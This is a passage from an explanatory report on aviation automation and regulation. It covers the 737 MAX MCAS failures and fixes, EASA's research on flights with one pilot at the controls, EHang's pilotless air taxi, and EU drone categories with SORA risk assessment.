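The crew could still turn the stabiliser with a hand wheel. The FAA later attributed the heavy force this required to the severe mistrim combined with excessive airspeed. Two brief nose-up trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact suggest that the crew had restored electrical power. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died.

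### The assumption about pilots

Boeing had rated a false MCAS activation "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily notice the stabiliser moving, pull back on the column, trim away the force at once and, if the movement continued, follow a procedure they had memorised.

Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about how pilots would respond for all its models. These matched FAA guidance, which assumed that a pilot would act immediately to relieve unusual control forces. Boeing also relied on guidance that a crew would respond within three seconds. The FAA's guidance on autopilot failures uses the same figure more cautiously. It requires a test pilot in climb or cruise to wait at least three seconds after noticing the fault before starting to recover, because real pilots may be slow.

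The rating determined how much redundancy MCAS needed. Indonesian investigators estimated from the MAX fleet's short record that a vane failed about once in a million hours. That was within the limit for a "major" failure but ten times the limit for a "hazardous" one. The estimate was very rough because it was based on one failure. The 737 family's longer record shows a lower rate, with 25 false stall warnings, mostly from faulty vanes, in more than 240 million hours. But neither rate would have been acceptable if a failed vane could bring down the aircraft. Because of the "major" rating, Boeing also didn't have to do the detailed failure analyses that might have exposed the dependence on one vane.

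Boeing tested the assumption by having pilots fly a simulator in which the stabiliser moved by itself. It did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement, so the control column did not shake and the pilots got no warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations of the software but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected the crew to trim each one out.

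The accident crews were not particularly slow. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds into the first activation, but used the trim switches only after about ten seconds. Pulling back had little lasting effect while the stabiliser kept moving. The fault also did not look like the runaway stabiliser in the memorised procedure, which moves continuously. MCAS stopped, gave way to the pilots' trim switches and then started again. The crew of the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, who had a third pilot in the cockpit to help, took three minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to use the cutout switches.

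Another warning might have pointed to the cause. Boeing had meant every MAX to have an alert for when the vanes' readings differed, but a software error made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not bought.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers account for all the alerts a failure could set off, and that the FAA develop validated methods for checking what pilots will do. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already found existing ways of assessing human error unsatisfactory.

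### The limits in the 2020 directive

The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, as reported in Aviation Week's *FAA Issues Final 737 MAX Return-To-Service Requirements*. Its airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition, required new software with these limits:

- **Two sensors.** The software compares both vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS shuts down for the rest of the flight, a warning light comes on, and mechanics must repair the fault before the next flight. This stops one bad vane from moving the tail. The differences of 21 and 59 degrees on the accident flights would have exceeded the threshold easily.
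- **One activation per event.** MCAS can act again only after the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold and risen past it once more. The pilots' trim switches no longer reset it, which prevents the cycle that wore down the Lion Air crew.
- **A cap on the total.** However many events occur, MCAS must leave the stabiliser where the pilot can control the nose with the column alone. This prevents several small movements from adding up to more than a person can pull against.

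The two flight control computers also check each other, so a computer fault cannot move the stabiliser unnoticed. The alert that warns pilots when the angle-of-attack vanes give different readings now works on every MAX, and pilots must train in a simulator.

The limits back each other up. If birds bent both vanes the same way at the same time, comparing their readings would not reveal the error, but MCAS would act only once and the pilot could control the aircraft with the column. The FAA found that no failure of MCAS in the new design requires the crew to carry out a procedure under time pressure. The regulator kept the pilot's ability to override MCAS but stopped relying on the crew to diagnose a failure quickly.

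Pilots' unions and victims' families wanted the FAA to require more changes. Many commenters asked for a third source of angle-of-attack data, because when only two vanes disagree, the system can't tell which is wrong. The FAA replied that MCAS doesn't need to keep working after a failure, since the aircraft can fly and land safely without it. That is a sound reason to let the system switch itself off, but it also explains why some commenters asked the FAA to remove MCAS altogether. The agency answered that the aircraft needs MCAS to meet the handling rules when everything works, but can continue safely without it after a fault, much as a twin-engine aircraft can after losing an engine.

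### What Congress changed

The directive applied only to the 737 MAX, but in December 2020 Congress changed the approval process with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Airliner manufacturers must now disclose to the FAA any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. For critical design features, the FAA must review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates any safety finding to the manufacturer. It must also approve each manufacturer employee who does certification work on its behalf. Boeing used to appoint these employees itself.

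Much of this is now in force. The FAA's power to approve those employees took effect in 2022. In 2024 the agency required large manufacturers to run formal programmes for finding and reducing hazards, and revised its rules for system safety assessments. An expert panel created under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's senior managers and other staff had very different views of the company's safety culture. The FAA still delegates work to manufacturers, and in 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority for three years.

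The rules for cockpit alerts have been harder to settle. The act barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system to help crews prioritise warnings. Two further versions of the MAX were not certified by then, and Congress exempted them so that their cockpits could match those already flying. In exchange, Congress required an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stall warning. Airlines must fit both to existing MAX aircraft within three years of the MAX 10's certification. Commenters had asked the FAA for both in 2020, but the agency found them unnecessary.

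### Too much automation, or a bad approval

Boeing arguably gave software a job that belonged to the airframe and the pilot. The best evidence is that it reduced the pilots' means of override. On older 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts a nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing disabled that feature while MCAS was acting, because a pilot at a high angle of attack is usually pulling back already and would have cancelled MCAS's command. Older models also had separate cutout switches for automatic and pilot trim, whereas either switch on the MAX cut off both.

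MCAS was simple automation, and the fix added more software to monitor it. The amount of automation seems less important than how much effect one false input could have and how easily the crew could reverse it.

Congressional investigators blamed design and oversight. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), from the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) adds production pressure from competition with the Airbus A320neo, and conflicts of interest among people representing the FAA. The outdated safety assessment supports this account. But delegation can't be the whole explanation, because the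 assumption about pilots matched FAA guidance, and the FAA accepted Boeing's proposal to leave MCAS out of the manuals. Government engineers applying the same guidance might well have approved the same design.

Others give more weight to the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, Indonesia's investigators named nine contributing factors and criticised the crew's coordination and the maintenance as well as the design. Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, blamed MCAS. The American safety board agreed about the software but objected that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures.

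Three 737 MAX crews faced this fault. One landed, but the other two crashed, even though each had two qualified pilots at the controls. Manufacturers that want to fly airliners with one pilot have to show that this pilot could cope with such a failure alone, or that no failure would require the pilot to intervene.

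## Airliners with one pilot and air taxis with none

European manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly an airliner for up to two and a half hours while the other sleeps, and EASA has so far declined to write rules for it. China's regulator has certified an aircraft that carries two passengers and no pilot. The two regulators judged these operations against very different baselines, so the Chinese approval may not be the bolder step it appears to be.

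### One pilot flying, one asleep

EU rules require two pilots on commercial flights in aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, and in all turbojets. Long flights often carry a third or fourth pilot so the crew can take turns resting. A proposal known as extended minimum-crew operations would allow these flights to carry only two. Both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing, but during the cruise one would leave the controls to rest.

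Airbus was studying this for the A350. An industry source said in Aviación al Día's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023) that the aircraft would have extra automatic protection against threats such as fire and engine failure, and an autopilot that kept working in more situations. Airbus said it was not studying flights with one pilot from start to finish. FlightGlobal reported that in July 2022 Airbus began flight tests of automated diversion, landing and taxiing on an A350, including a test with a simulated incapacitated pilot.

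Airline pilots already fly alone for short periods. European guidance lets a tired pilot nap for up to 45 minutes and then take 20 minutes to wake up fully before resuming control, which can leave the other pilot in sole charge for about an hour. Under the manufacturers' proposal, one pilot would routinely fly alone for 120 to 150 minutes.

EASA requires flights with one pilot at the controls to be as safe as flights with two. It commissioned a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, funded by the EU's research programme. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, June 2025) combines the results. The researchers listed situations that a crew may meet in cruise, such as a fuel leak, a thunderstorm or an unruly passenger. For each, they described how two pilots deal with it and worked out what would change with only one at the controls. They drew on earlier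 literature, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments by the German Aerospace Centre.

### Waking up to an engine fire

People think poorly just after waking, a state called sleep inertia. Earlier research suggests that it can last up to 35 minutes. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, tested how it affects a crew in an emergency.

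Five crews came to an A320 simulator at three in the morning, after less than four hours of sleep on average. From 6:30, the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat. For three crews, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. In the other two crews, the captain flew alone for the full two and a half hours, and the same events occurred about 40 minutes after both pilots were back on duty.

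| Average minutes after the fire began | Woken early (3 crews) | Rested as planned (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine set to idle | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Fire button pressed | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| First extinguisher released | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Second extinguisher released | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Fire warning cleared | 6.1 | 2.3 |

The experiment found no clear harm to the crews' speed. Both groups took about as long to complete the urgent steps. The crews woken early took longer on the last step, which is not time-critical, mostly because one crew needed 11 minutes.

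One of the three pilots woken early did not feel fit to act, though, and the captain managed both jobs with more effort. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep at the controls. They had also gone without the coffee and snacks they would normally use to stay alert.

These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. If one of three woken pilots is unfit to act, the true share could be from about 1 to 91 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The pilots whose sleep the researchers could measure woke from light sleep in the morning, and waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably be worse. Sleep inertia also affects accuracy more than speed. But no crew flew the same route with both pilots on duty throughout for comparison, so some of the captains' fatigue may have come from the early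 start.

Fischer and colleagues wanted ten crews, each flying both versions, but had five after ten months of recruiting. They offered no payment beyond expenses, and the subject had become politically sensitive among pilots.

### Deciding without a colleague

The second experiment, in an A350 simulator in Munich, tested judgement more than speed. For *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) gave nine crews two problems each. In one, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then got much worse while the weather closed the nearest suitable airport. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed over the North Atlantic. This time the captain rested and a more junior pilot usually flew. The captain stayed awake, waiting in a briefing room or at the coffee bar until called.

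Every solo pilot worked through the hydraulic checklists correctly. Most found the medical emergency manageable, and several credited the A350's automation, saying an older Airbus would have been much harder. But three rated their mental workload during the hydraulic failure at 8 or more out of 10. One solo pilot disconnected the autopilot by accident and noticed only because a warning sounded.

In eight of the 18 runs, the solo pilot chose where to divert before the captain had fully returned to duty. The crew later changed four of those choices. One pilot had picked Lisbon without noticing that it had closed, and found the mistake while explaining the plan to the captain. A large part of a second pilot's role is to have decisions explained to them, and a pilot flying alone can follow a mistaken plan for a long time before explaining it to anyone.

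The procedure barred a returning captain from acting or making decisions for 15 minutes, to allow for sleep inertia. Captains broke this rule in five of the nine medical runs and six of the nine hydraulic ones. Pilots called the fixed wait artificial, and their objection had some merit, because these captains had not been asleep and a captain is legally responsible for the flight. In a real emergency, however, the crew would have two poor choices. They could delay decisions while a damaged aircraft flew on, as one first officer did by continuing towards Iceland to wait for the captain, or they could involve a captain who had just woken, though people are bad at judging how impaired they are after sleep.

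Pilots also worried that it would be awkward to wake a captain for something that turned out to be trivial. If airlines used the rest periods to justify longer flights, calling for help could use up the crew's legal hours and end the trip early. The solo pilot would then have a reason to delay calling, even when calling early is safest.

### When the pilot at the controls falls ill

Each pilot also watches the other for signs of illness. In a 1971 simulation in which pilots acted out subtle incapacitation, their colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. According to Zon and Roelen, a monitoring system would have to do roughly as well.

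They found no equipment that could. Cameras can detect drooping eyelids, though perhaps not reliably in bright sun or behind sunglasses. A colleague also notices sweating, a change of colour or an illogical command, and can ask what is wrong. Software that looks for odd inputs has little data during cruise, when the pilot may touch nothing for long stretches. A cabin crew member could look in every 15 minutes, but that is a long time compared with 90 seconds, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

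Mild incapacitation may be quite common. Pilots surveyed for the project reported noticing it in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*). The survey did not define the term, and many of these cases were probably tiredness. Older accident records give firmer evidence about severe cases. Between 1980 and 1989, pilots on scheduled American airline flights became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on aircraft with a single pilot.

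Those deaths are strong evidence against flying a whole trip with one pilot. They are weaker evidence against the cruise proposal, which keeps a second pilot on board, perhaps a few steps away, and relies on the autopilot to hold the aircraft steady until that pilot takes over. But after a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person may have as little as 15 seconds to act usefully. A sleeping second pilot would have to wake, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time.

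Toilet breaks are also a problem, because the solo pilot must stay strapped in and healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them. If the pilot cannot wait, someone who may have just woken up has to take over.

### Why "not demonstrated" falls short of "dangerous"

Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA's own summary limited that conclusion to the scope of the research, with current cockpit design as the reference. Neither claimed to have shown that the proposal would cause more accidents. But the applicant has to prove equivalence, so a lack of evidence counts against approval even when it does not show that the proposal would be harmful.

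The manufacturers were partly responsible for that lack. The proposal depends on new equipment to detect a sick pilot, support the briefing when the second pilot returns and check the solo pilot's actions. The manufacturers told the researchers that their aircraft would have monitoring systems but gave no details of how these would work or how well. Zon and Roelen therefore could not assume that the systems would bring any particular benefit. A company may have good commercial reasons to keep an unfinished design private, but it can hardly expect that design to count towards approval.

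EASA defined the goal as an equivalent *overall* level of safety, which would let a gain in one part of the flight make up for a loss in another. For instance, better-rested pilots might land more safely after a night over the ocean. The researchers mostly applied a stricter test, going through the situations one at a time, and identified some in which they could not show equivalence. The stricter test probably did not change the answer, because the study could not establish that pilots would be better rested, and in the A320 experiment the benefit of the nap was mixed.

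The finding on cross-checking is the hardest for manufacturers to answer, and a larger experiment would not remove the objection. Two pilots catch each other's mistakes throughout a flight. Software can check some predictable actions, such as whether the pilot is about to shut down the wrong engine, but Zon and Roelen found no technology or procedure that replaces the rest of this cross-checking.

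### The positions, and what EASA plans next

Pilots' organisations oppose the idea outright. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, an August 2025 paper for ICAO's Assembly by the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), argued that automation should be "a resource for flight crews, not a replacement". The federations said the underlying motive for the proposal was economic, and that new pilots learn by working beside experienced ones for the whole flight. They also cited research as showing that flying alone increases fatigue. That goes further than the findings of Fischer and colleagues, who could not separate the effect of being alone from that of a long, early shift. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported that the president of the American pilots' union ALPA called removing pilots from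 the flight deck "a dangerous idea". These groups have jobs to protect, which is a reason to check their claims, but the research supports them on cross-checking and incapacitation.

Manufacturers argue that modern automation lets one pilot safely fly long stretches of cruise alone, and that aircraft designed for this would do it better than today's. Airlines would need fewer pilots on long routes, but only if two pilots were allowed to work longer flights than they are now. Zon and Roelen assumed that the limits on working hours would not change, and so expected no economic benefit.

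In January 2025, EASA moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030. After the study, it said its rulemaking would focus on "smart cockpit" technology for crews of two, and that it would consider smaller crews only if data from normal flights showed a safety benefit. This is a sensible way to gather evidence before anyone relies on the new systems. A camera designed to detect incapacitation can run for years on flights with two pilots, and researchers can compare its alarms with what the other pilot noticed. Piedmont Airlines tested early collision-avoidance units in a similar way. Sleep inertia would still need separate experiments.

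### An air taxi with nobody to wake

The EH216-S, made by the Guangzhou company EHang, has two seats, sixteen electric propellers and no flight controls for passengers. It can fly about 30 kilometres at up to 130 kilometres per hour. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) had no airworthiness rules for such an aircraft, so in February 2022 it issued special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design. They covered the structure and propulsion, as for any aircraft, as well as the data link and ground control station, because the aircraft needs both to operate as intended.

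The CAAC certified the design in October 2023. In March 2025 it gave operating certificates to an EHang subsidiary in Guangzhou and a joint venture in Hefei, which allowed them to sell sightseeing flights from their own sites, but not taxi flights to any address in a city.

The aircraft makes fewer decisions than EHang's description of it as autonomous suggests. The operator sets the route before take-off. The computers keep the aircraft on that route, balance the propellers and respond to faults according to logic that engineers wrote beforehand. Staff in a control centre follow the flight over a mobile network and can intervene. The aircraft is closer to automatic than autonomous under the distinction EASA draws for drones, but it is new in carrying passengers.

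By the time of certification, EHang had reported about 40,000 trial flights by this family of aircraft. Even if none had a serious failure, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that such failures happen less than once in about 13,000 flights. So, as with airliners, approval has to be based mainly on the design, including the spare propellers and the ability to land soon after a fault.

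### The American applicants

Wisk Aero, a Boeing subsidiary in California, wants the FAA to certify a four-seat air taxi with no pilot on board. It has aimed to start passenger service around the end of the decade. The aircraft would fly planned routes, and supervisors on the ground would each oversee several at once. Wisk intends to use software that follows fixed, written logic and to keep machine-learning components out of the functions that fly the aircraft. It aims to meet the airliner standard of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

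The FAA has built its air taxi policy around pilots. Its October 2024 rule for aircraft that take off vertically and then fly on wings set out how their pilots should train and qualify, and the leading American applicants chose to start with a pilot on board. Wisk, which plans to fly without one, must therefore win approval for its aircraft and also persuade the agency to settle who is legally in command of it, how its supervisors qualify and how air traffic controllers should handle it.

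Reliable Robotics, another Californian company, is taking smaller steps. It is automating the Cessna Caravan, an existing single-engine aircraft, and plans to begin with cargo. The FAA accepted its certification plan in 2023, and later that year the company flew a Caravan with nobody on board and a remote pilot about 50 miles away. The company intends to keep a pilot in the cockpit when the system enters service and move that pilot to the ground later. An operator would then have a record from normal flights before anyone relied on the automation alone. EASA now wants something similar from Airbus.

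### Why Europe held back and China approved

Much of the European study concerns what happens when control passes from one pilot to another. If the pilot flying alone falls ill, someone has to notice, wake the other pilot, explain the situation and wait until that pilot is fully alert. The EH216-S avoids these problems because nobody on board is supposed to take over. It depends entirely on its own equipment and the people on the ground. Where and how the aircraft fly probably explains more of the difference between the two cases than any other factor. On a short sightseeing route, the EH216-S can respond to almost any fault by landing at a site minutes away, which it could not do in the middle of the Atlantic. An airliner crew that loses two hydraulic systems between Scotland and Iceland has to weigh weather, runway length and flying time when none of the options is good, and nobody has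 shown that software can make that choice as well as two pilots can.

The baseline for comparison matters nearly as much. Two-pilot airliners are among the safest forms of transport, and any change to the crew has to match their record. No pilotless sightseeing service existed before EHang's, so the CAAC had no record to hold it to. It could compare the aircraft with a small helicopter or decide what risk was acceptable. Autoland had an even lower baseline because the alternative was an aircraft with nobody able to fly it.

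Roelen and van Droogenbroeck give the number of passengers as one of the main reasons Europe requires two pilots in large aircraft but allows one in some small ones. An A350 can carry more than 300 people, and an EH216-S carries two. At the same crash rate per flight, a full A350 would cause at least 150 times as many deaths. This is a good reason for a regulator to try new automation on small aircraft first, but each passenger's own risk is the same however many others are aboard. EASA has accepted this point for air taxis. Its 2019 conditions require them to meet the airliner standard of one in a billion when they carry paying passengers, however few seats they have.

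Industrial policy is the hardest explanation to measure. China's government named the "low-altitude economy", meaning drones, air taxis and the services around them, as a source of growth in its 2024 work report, and Hefei's city government promised EHang financial support. A regulator in that position has reasons to approve. But Europe also has an aircraft industry to promote, and EASA still turned down a proposal that its largest manufacturer wanted. Policy may also have influenced what the CAAC approved first, since a short tourist flight lets a government demonstrate the technology at limited risk. Outsiders can read the European study in detail, including the mistakes individual crews made. Regulators seldom publish the full safety analysis behind a certificate, and without the CAAC's, outsiders can't easily tell whether political support lowered the standard or only sped up the work.

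## European drone rules and the ban on autonomous flight without prior authorisation

In Europe, an air taxi like EHang's would need certification because it carries passengers, while a small camera drone can take off without approval. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (European Commission, 2019), which has applied since 31 December 2020, sorts drone flights by the danger they pose to people not involved in them. With small exceptions, an authority must assess the operation or the company behind it before anyone may plan a flight in which no person can intervene.

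### What each category demands before a flight

The open category is for low-risk flights with drones under 25 kilograms. The remote pilot normally keeps the drone in sight, within 120 metres of the ground and away from crowds, and the drone may not drop anything or carry dangerous goods. These flights need no prior authorisation, although most operators have to register and pilots of all but the lightest drones must pass an online test.

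A flight that breaks any of these conditions usually falls into the specific category. EASA's *Specific category* describes the ways to get permission:

- **Declaration.** If the flight matches a standard scenario written into the regulation, the operator declares this and waits for the national authority to confirm that the declaration is complete.
- **Authorisation.** The operator assesses the risks of the planned flights, or uses an assessment that EASA has already made for a common type of flight, and applies to the national authority.
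- **Operator certificate.** The national authority examines the company itself and may then let it approve some or all of its own flights.

The certified category covers carrying people, carrying dangerous goods that could seriously endanger others, and flying over crowds with drones whose design needs a certificate. An authority can also place an operation in this category if it sees no other way to control the risk.

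| Category | Check before the flight | Automatic drones | Autonomous drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | None for the individual flight | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Specific | Declaration, authorisation or operator certificate | Allowed | Possible |
| Certified | Certificates for the drone and the operator, and a licence for the remote pilot where applicable | Allowed | Possible |

A company with the broadest operator certificate could approve its own autonomous flights, within the terms the authority set. The FAA similarly relied on Boeing's internal checks, though a mistake by a drone company would usually endanger far fewer people.

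### Where the ban comes from

The regulation bans autonomous drones from the open category only implicitly, through the duties it gives operators and remote pilots. In that category, the operator must name a remote pilot for every flight, and the pilot must be able to keep control of the drone. In the specific category, an operator planning an autonomous operation may allocate the pilot's tasks differently. Those tasks include avoiding crewed aircraft and ending a flight that has become dangerous. If nobody can intervene, the drone has to do both, and the operator is responsible for making sure that it can.

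EASA says the ban exists because autonomous drones are difficult to check. In the open category, a manufacturer typically declares that its product meets the technical requirements for its class, and the buyer looks for the label. No authority asks how the drone would handle an emergency its designers didn't foresee. In the specific category, the authority can ask for more evidence as the risk rises.

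This reason depends on how the EU has set up the open category, which it could change. It could create a class for autonomous drones and have an independent laboratory test each model once, so that buyers would not need individual approval. Critics can also point to EASA's own risk method, which puts a single drone of up to 250 grams, flying no faster than 25 metres per second, in the lowest class of ground risk everywhere except over crowds. The operator of an autonomous drone that light still needs permission, even though the method would require little evidence about its design.

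The risk of collision with crewed aircraft is a stronger argument for the ban. A remote pilot in the open category must scan the sky for crewed aircraft and stop the flight if one comes too close. Without a pilot, the drone itself would have to detect a low-flying helicopter and avoid it, and the class label does not guarantee that it can.

### Two meanings of "autonomous"

The regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". EASA's public explanation instead uses the drone's ability to handle unexpected situations by itself, so a flight could be allowed in the open category under one definition but not the other.

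Suppose a farmer's drone can find its way around trees and power lines, and can choose a landing place if a motor fails. The farmer stands in the field with a controller and can take over at any moment. This drone is autonomous according to EASA's explanation, which would keep it out of the open category. It is not autonomous under the regulation, so the farmer may fly it in that category if the flight meets the other conditions. A drone that flies a preset route with no radio link has no artificial intelligence, so it is not autonomous according to EASA's explanation, but it is under the regulation, and its operator would need authorisation.

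The farmer probably has the better legal case, because the regulation is binding, unlike EASA's answer to a public question. The regulation also expressly allows some light drones to follow their pilot by themselves, up to 50 metres away.

The legal definition of autonomous operation does not quite match the ban. Pilots in the open category don't have to be able to keep control of a free-flight aircraft, such as a model glider that nobody can steer after launch. Such a flight seems to meet the definition, yet it needs no authorisation. The other exception is for a lost radio link, when many drones fly home by themselves and nobody can intervene. The rules allow this as a response to a fault, but an operator in the open category could not plan a whole flight that way.

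### How SORA measures risk

Most operators who need an individual authorisation use the specific operations risk assessment (SORA), developed by an international group of aviation authorities called JARUS. EASA adopted the current version, 2.5, in September 2025. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets the aim of making drones no more dangerous to people outside the operation than crewed aircraft. The targets are fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, and fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per ten million flight hours where pilots mainly avoid each other by sight, or per billion where air traffic controllers separate them.

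The operator works out a ground risk class from the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people below. Measures such as a parachute can lower the class. An air risk class, from a to d, describes how often the drone is likely to meet crewed aircraft. A table combines the two into a specific assurance and integrity level, or SAIL, from I to VI. At a higher SAIL, the operator may lose control of the flight less often, and the authority needs more evidence.

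The ground classes work roughly like powers of ten. If the drone loses control *L* times per flight hour, over *D* people per square metre, and each crash would kill everyone within *A* square metres, the expected number of deaths per flight hour is:

L × D × A

Suppose a crash affects 50 square metres of a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre, or 0.003 per square metre. Each crash would then kill 0.15 people on average. To stay below one death per million hours, the operator could lose control no more than about once in 150,000 hours. If roofs protect nine in ten people and a parachute makes the impact a tenth as deadly, the limit becomes about once in 1,500 hours. SORA gives credit for such measures in steps of about a factor of ten.

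### An inspection drone over a suburb

A company wants to inspect power lines in a suburb with a drone 2 metres across and a top speed of 30 metres per second, flying beyond the pilot's sight. SORA's ground risk table puts the flight in class 6, based on the column for drones of up to 3 metres and 35 metres per second and the row for places with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre. The company has to use the density of the most populated part of the flight area and the safety margin around it, so it can't average a housing estate with the fields next door.

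The company can lower the ground risk class by one point if the drone is unlikely to break through a roof and most people below are indoors, and by another if it has good enough evidence that the drone's parachute works. Together these reductions bring the class to 4. If the air risk class is b, meaning a low but real chance of meeting a crewed aircraft, the operation is rated SAIL III, compared with SAIL V if the company could claim neither reduction.

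The same drone gets very different results elsewhere, with the air risk held at b:

| Area below | People per square kilometre | Ground risk class | SAIL with no reduction | SAIL with both reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small farms | 40 | 4 | III | II |
| Houses on large plots | 400 | 5 | IV | II |
| Suburb | 3,000 | 6 | V | III |
| City centre | 20,000 | 7 | VI | IV |

The starting class would be 8 over a tightly packed crowd. SORA only covers classes up to 7, so the operation would have to move to the certified category unless the class were reduced.

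The SAIL also determines who checks the design. Up to SAIL III, the national authority may accept a statement from the designer that the drone meets the requirements. At SAIL IV, EASA should verify the design and issue a report. At SAIL V and VI, the drone should have a type certificate, the kind of approval that airliners need. The company could rely on its manufacturer's statement to fly over the suburb if it can claim both reductions, but it would need a report from EASA to fly over the city centre with the same software.

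In air risk class c, the SAIL is at least IV however empty the ground is, and in class d it is always VI. A drone flying out of sight also needs some means of avoiding other aircraft, except in class a, where crewed aircraft are extremely rare. EASA gives part of northern Sweden as an example. In class b, at low height, EASA expects the drone to avoid traffic mostly by descending quickly to a level where crewed aircraft don't fly.

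### What SORA asks about automation and human error

SORA has 17 safety objectives, covering matters from maintenance to weather. An operator may have to meet each one at low, medium or high robustness, which combines how well a measure works with how good the evidence for it is. The weaker of the two counts, so an excellent safety system with poor evidence gets a low rating. Three objectives deal most directly with automation and human error:

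| Objective | SAIL I | SAIL II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V | SAIL VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic protection when a person's error would take the drone outside its safe flying limits | – | – | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Safe recovery from other human errors | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Controls and displays that suit the crew | – | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

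A dash means the operator doesn't have to show the authority anything. The errors EASA has in mind are often mundane, such as loading a package badly so that it falls off, or forgetting to extend an antenna mast, which shortens the radio range. A drone might guard against such mistakes by prompting the pilot to confirm a command or by monitoring its own battery. An inspection or analysis of the controls and displays is enough at the low level. The medium level requires demonstrations or simulations, and at the high level the evaluation also covers the crew's workload in an emergency.

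The inspection company would need to meet all three objectives at the low level over the suburb and at the medium level over the city centre. Over the small farms, with both reductions, it would need to meet only the objective for controls and displays.

Under SORA, operators also get credit for having a person watch the flight. Keeping the drone in sight can lower the air risk class by one step, though not to class a, and observing the ground during the flight can lower the ground risk class by one point. Human supervision is one safety measure among several under SORA, whereas the open category requires it. An operator who flies without it loses the credit but can try to compensate with a parachute, a less busy flight area or better equipment for avoiding traffic.

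That flexibility makes autonomous operations possible in the specific category, but EASA wrote much of the method with a crew in mind. It defines an operation as "in control" when the remote crew can manage the situation, which is an awkward test for a flight that nobody can influence. EASA does recognise in its glossary that in autonomous flights the drone carries out the procedures for abnormal situations. But none of the 17 objectives directly covers the quality of the drone's decisions. An authority would mostly have to assess this under the general objective on system safety and reliability, which will be harder if the software learned its behaviour from data.

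### Keeping a failure inside the approved area

Containment limits the damage when a drone goes out of control. The operator defines the area of normal flight and surrounds it with a margin in which the drone can still recover. If the drone crosses the outer edge of that margin, the operator or an automatic system must end the flight immediately. The drone should then come down in a buffer on the ground beyond that edge. In the simplest case, the buffer is as wide as the flight's maximum height.

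The operator must also consider the people living beyond the buffer, in case the drone flies away. Under SORA, the area to consider extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. For the inspection drone, that is 5.4 kilometres. The operator uses the average population density of this area, because a runaway drone might go in any direction.

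At SAIL III, the inspection drone needs only low containment if the surrounding area averages fewer than 50,000 people per square kilometre and no outdoor crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within a kilometre. With low containment, the drone should leave its approved volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours. If 60,000 people attend an open-air concert within a kilometre, the drone needs medium containment. No single failure may then carry it beyond the buffer, and any software whose errors could carry it that far must be developed to a recognised standard.

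A lower SAIL can require stricter containment. If the company flew over farms at SAIL II, next to a city averaging 20,000 people per square kilometre, it would need medium containment even without the concert. At a lower SAIL, the authority asks for less evidence that the drone will stay under control, so it needs more evidence that a runaway drone will not reach the city.

The containment requirement may be the most useful part of SORA for autonomous drones. An operator can meet the medium requirement with a separate system that ends the flight when the drone leaves its approved volume. Such a system can be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, even if they cannot fully predict the software that chooses the route. It does not protect people inside the approved area, so an operator with unpredictable software would do best to start where there are few people.

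### Earning a wider permission by flying

SORA also partly answers the complaint that limits on autonomy prevent operators from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting them. For some objectives, a designer can use test hours without a loss of control as evidence: 30 hours for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II and 3,000 for SAIL III. EASA derived these figures from the same statistics that make test flights impractical as evidence of an airliner's safety. 3,000 such hours can support a failure rate of about one in 1,000 hours, which can be acceptable for a drone because most of its crashes would hit nobody.

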